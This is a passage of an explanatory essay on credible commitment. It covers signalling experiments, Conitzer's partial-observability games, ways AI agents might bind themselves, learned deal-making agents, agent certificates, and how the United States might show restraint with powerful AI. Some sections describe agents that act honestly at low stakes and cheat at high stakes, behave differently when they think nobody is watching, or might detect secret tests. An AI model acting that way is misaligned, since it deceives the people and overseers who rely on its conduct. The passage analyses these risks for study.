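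Followers mostly trusted the signal. Across the sessions with noise, they answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases. If followers trust the signal, a leader facing 10% noise expects 4.48 from S and 3.52 from C, and S remains better until the signal is wrong 25% of the time. A follower who trusts every signal also loses little against a leader who always plays S, averaging 2.24 instead of 2.40.

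The leaders' choices in the final rounds were statistically consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. There were too few signals of C to test the followers' part of that equilibrium adequately, so the results are stronger evidence against Bagwell's prediction than for van Damme and Hurkens's. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Müller's follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, attributes the results to the quality of the signal rather than to players knowing who moved first.

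Human error may help the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment regains its value if players usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, as people do in Heitzig and Potham's model.

Doubt matters on the assurance view too, and its effect depends on how the follower treats it. In the office example, the promise not to lock the door raises a traveller's worst-case chance of catching a train from 0 to 0.8. Suppose the traveller is only 99% sure that the robot can't break the promise. If they treat the remaining 1% as ordinary chance, their estimate is still 0.792. If they plan for every action they can't exclude, it drops back to 0. A strictly cautious follower therefore needs certainty, which few real commitments can provide.

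### When some actions look alike

Sometimes a follower can observe part of the leader's behaviour very well and the rest not at all. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a guard who can stand in one visible place or in either of two hidden ones. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often the guard is in the visible place, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden places.

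In Conitzer's main example, only the row player can build a reputation for playing in a particular way. Her payoff comes first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If outsiders can't tell any of the row player's actions apart, she plays a, the column player replies with B, and she gets 2. If they can tell all four actions apart, she can play a and b half the time each. The column player is then willing to play A, and the row player averages 6.5.

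Suppose a looks the same as b, and c looks the same as d. The row player's promise to play b is worthless, because she would always rather play a and nobody would notice. But people can see how often she plays c or d rather than a or b. Her best option is to play a and d half the time each, while the column player divides his choices equally between A and B. This gives her a payoff of 3.5. If he played A more often, she would secretly replace d with c, and he would no longer want to play A.

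A small loss of observability can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In one of Conitzer's constructions, the follower can take a safe action worth 0.5 or bet that the leader will not use a particular action. With ten possible actions, a winning bet is worth 0.55 and a losing bet is worth nothing. If the follower can see that the leader uses each action a tenth of the time, each bet is worth 0.495 on average, so the follower plays safe, which is what the leader wants. But if any two of the ten actions look alike, the leader will never use the less profitable one, and the follower can safely bet on that. The leader's payoff can then fall from above 0.99 to 0.01 or less.

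Conitzer also constructs the opposite case, in which the leader gets almost the full benefit of commitment as soon as outsiders can distinguish two groups of actions. This case may be more typical, since in simulations with 1,000 random games of each size, most of the value of commitment came from going from one group to two.

A leader can also gain by remaining ignorant. In another example, a trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each player and later reveals what it told the leader. This raises the leader's payoff from 1 to about 6.3, but only if the leader doesn't know what the mediator told the follower. If she knew, she could exploit it without anyone noticing, and the follower would stop taking the advice.

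### Ways to bind oneself

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys the ways advanced AI systems might make commitments to each other. Most of these methods have human counterparts.

The simplest way to make a restriction binding and visible is to remove an option physically or set up a machine that responds automatically. Outsiders can understand a simple device even if they can't understand its owner. But simple devices can't carry out complicated agreements, and they handle surprises badly. For example, unexpected weather has nearly caused accidental nuclear launches. The owner may also have arranged a way around the device before showing it to anyone.

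A penalty can also bind, as the house buyer's bet did. Two parties can each put money in escrow and lose it if they break the agreement, and a program on a blockchain can hold and transfer the money automatically. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such a program still needs a reliable source of information about events outside the blockchain. For example, it can't enforce an agreement about the condition of a building unless someone trustworthy reports that condition.

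Reputation works like a penalty whose size depends on future business. Suppose an agent expects 20 more deals worth 5 each and would lose them all by breaking its word. Its promise is credible as long as it would gain less than 100 by breaking it. Leskelä warns that an agent may behave honestly while the stakes are low and then cheat when they are high. The danger is greater if cheating would eliminate the parties who could punish it.

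Agents that can't judge each other's intentions could pay for a far more capable system to check them. If they built it together, none of them could easily bias it. However, the checks might cost more than the agreements were worth. It is also unclear how much more capable the system would have to be, given that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 nerve cells.

A network of agents might establish trust with less effort. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for C to A. But trust weakens along a chain. If each link is 90% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of five links is 59% reliable.

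Agents could also inspect each other's programs. Early work on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would be transparent enough for this, but Leskelä thinks systems built like current ones could be as hard to read as human brains. Even a system that had redesigned itself to be readable might have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. If an agent appoints a simpler delegate to make the deal, the other side also has to trust that the delegate's owner won't interfere.

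Many of these methods work better for promises than for threats because the methods require the other side's cooperation. A trading partner has a reason to pay for an inspection that confirms a promise. The target of a threat can refuse to inspect anything, and may be better off refusing. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since their owner can build them without the target's help.

### Promises that depend on other promises

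Conditional commitments can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can easily become circular. If two people each promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, their promises don't settle what they will do, because they keep them if both cooperate and also if neither does.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model by Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem. In that model, each player's commitment specifies a response to the other player's commitment rather than to their action. For example, each player might give a referee a written rule such as "Match", which means "cooperate if the other player also submitted Match, and otherwise defect". The referee can read both rules and work out both actions immediately.

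In Zhu and colleagues' version of the dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0, and the other gets −3. If both submit Match, each gets −1. If one player submits anything else instead, the other defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching. Players can also submit no rule, which makes the commitments voluntary.

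A computer program can follow the Match rule by checking whether the other program's text is identical to its own. But it would defect against an equally cooperative program written slightly differently. A more flexible program could simulate the other and copy its choice. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, unless each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulating program would defect 95% of the time.

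These methods require a lot of openness. Zhu and colleagues note that players in Kalai and colleagues' model have to reveal their commitment strategies. In the later model from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), players have to reveal their source code.

### Agents that learn to make deals

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that requires less openness. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and accepts or rejects the whole plan. If all the agents accept, they must carry it out; otherwise, each chooses its action freely. Each agent's commitment therefore depends on everyone else's, but no agent has to reveal how it makes decisions.

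The agents learn by trial and error, and each tries to maximise only its own reward. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it accounts for how they affect the others' willingness to accept. In one version of the method, training also discourages proposals that would leave anyone worse off than no deal would.

Zhu and colleagues compared their agents with three alternatives:

- agents that learn independently and can't make commitments
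- agents that can agree on contracts with payments between them
- agents that can follow a mediator trained to maximise everyone's total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and they defected when there was no deal. Independent agents and agents with contracts both ended up defecting. Agents with a mediator came second in one version, but in another they never settled on cooperation or defection.

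In a longer game, two agents started at opposite ends of a line. Each step an agent took towards the other's starting point raised its own payoff by 1 per round but lowered the other agent's by 2 per round. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to stay apart, while the others did not.

A third game had no deal that would benefit both players in a single round. One player could get 2 only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got 0. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agents commit to several rounds at once, and the agents learned to take turns. Taking turns for 16 rounds earns each player a total of 8.

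The method also worked in groups of up to ten agents, where each agent could contribute to a common fund or benefit from the others' contributions without contributing itself. With the additional training rule, the agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals.

These experiments show that selfish agents can learn to find and accept good deals when the simulation enforces those deals. They don't test whether agents can learn to trust each other, because the simulation automatically carried out every plan that all the agents had accepted.

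### Knowing which AI agent made the promise

Outside a simulation, a person dealing with an AI agent may not know who is responsible for it or whether its owner has modified it. Chan and colleagues propose systems that would provide this information. One would link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link could remain confidential unless something went wrong. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own identifier, since two copies of the same model may have different users and tools.

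A reliable certificate could make a restriction on an agent's actions visible by stating which tools the agent can use or how much it can do without human approval. But the person relying on the certificate also has to know that it belongs to the copy of the agent they are dealing with and is still up to date.

Chan and colleagues say certificates should cover only what someone can check. It may be impossible to establish that an agent will never break a particular rule. Certifiers can also be careless. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because a weak certificate attracts those who most need to look honest.

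An owner may also be able to stop an agent from keeping a commitment without changing the agent's intentions. If the promise exists only in the agent's programming, the owner can shut the agent down.

Some agents might keep their word even to people who can't check. Leskelä suggests that an agent could value honesty for its own sake, or could follow a general policy of keeping its commitments. Such a policy could benefit the agent if others recognised it, because they would be willing to make deals they couldn't supervise. But honesty alone doesn't make an agent credible, since a dishonest agent would also claim to be honest.

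The agent's history is evidence of its honesty only if a dishonest agent would have behaved differently. Suppose someone thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or a cheat who breaks 30% of its promises when it thinks nobody is watching. If the agent keeps ten promises while it thinks it is unobserved, the chance that it is honest rises to 97%. If it knows someone is watching, and a cheat would also keep all ten, the chance stays at 50%. A capable agent that suspects a secret test would be much harder to assess.

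### A promise not to use overwhelming power

Some people expect the first country to own AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks to gain lasting dominance over every other country. If other governments thought the United States was about to gain such power, they might start a war to prevent it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They don't assume that such dominance is possible, because the fear of it could be dangerous even if it isn't.

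In the simplest model, the United States is either a restrained type, which gains nothing from dominating others, or an aggressive type, which gains V. A rival sees what the United States has promised and decides whether to attack before the United States becomes too powerful. If the aggressive type would lose at least V by breaking the promise, it will keep it. Both types make the same promise, so the rival doesn't learn which one it faces, but it doesn't need to know because both will keep the promise.

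Suppose an aggressive state's gain from breaking the promise, V, is 100. If it would lose only 30 in reputation, it will still break the promise and come out 70 ahead. Spending 30 on a goodwill gesture doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would spend 30 to avoid an early war and then gain 100. A deposit that the United States would lose only by breaking its promise does change its incentives, but the deposit would have to be worth at least 100.

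Dominance might be so valuable that no ordinary penalty could match it. Other countries would have little power left to punish the United States, and American voters might not want to. A deposit that looks enormous today could seem trivial after years of rapid economic growth. The country's intentions might also change if new leaders took office or if having so much power changed what its leaders wanted. These problems are why Patell and Guest think the hardest case is the one in which rivals are sure that the United States alone will gain such power.

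They consider many possible measures, including these:

| Measure | How it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help | Training is unreliable, and owners can reverse it |
| Give Congress more control over the use of force | A president would pay a higher political price for a first strike | A law about long operations involving troops might not cover a quick attack by machines |
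| Keep American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them | The United States might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | They couldn't carry out a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons could remain |
| Disable important military systems automatically after a first strike | Punishment wouldn't depend on anyone's courage | A false alarm could be disastrous |

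The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. A narrower restriction might be easier to build. A missile that shuts down in foreign airspace only has to determine its own location, while one that fires only in self-defence has to recognise an attack.

Removing the dangerous options would reassure rivals completely, if they could verify it. They would have to know that the AI systems they had heard about couldn't or wouldn't help with an attack, and that there were no secret ones. A system that refused to plan an attack might still invent technology that made one possible, or help build a successor without the same limits.

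The task is easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a dominant United States destroyed it, and 10 by starting a war now. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of destruction is above 10%. The rival sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will achieve it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy the rival. The overall chance is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If modest measures reduced the last figure to 35%, the overall chance would fall to 8.75% and the rival would wait.

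The promise may not need to last forever, because rivals might expect to catch up. But some measures could backfire. For instance, if the United States announced special rules for AI-designed weapons, its rivals might conclude that it was close to having them.
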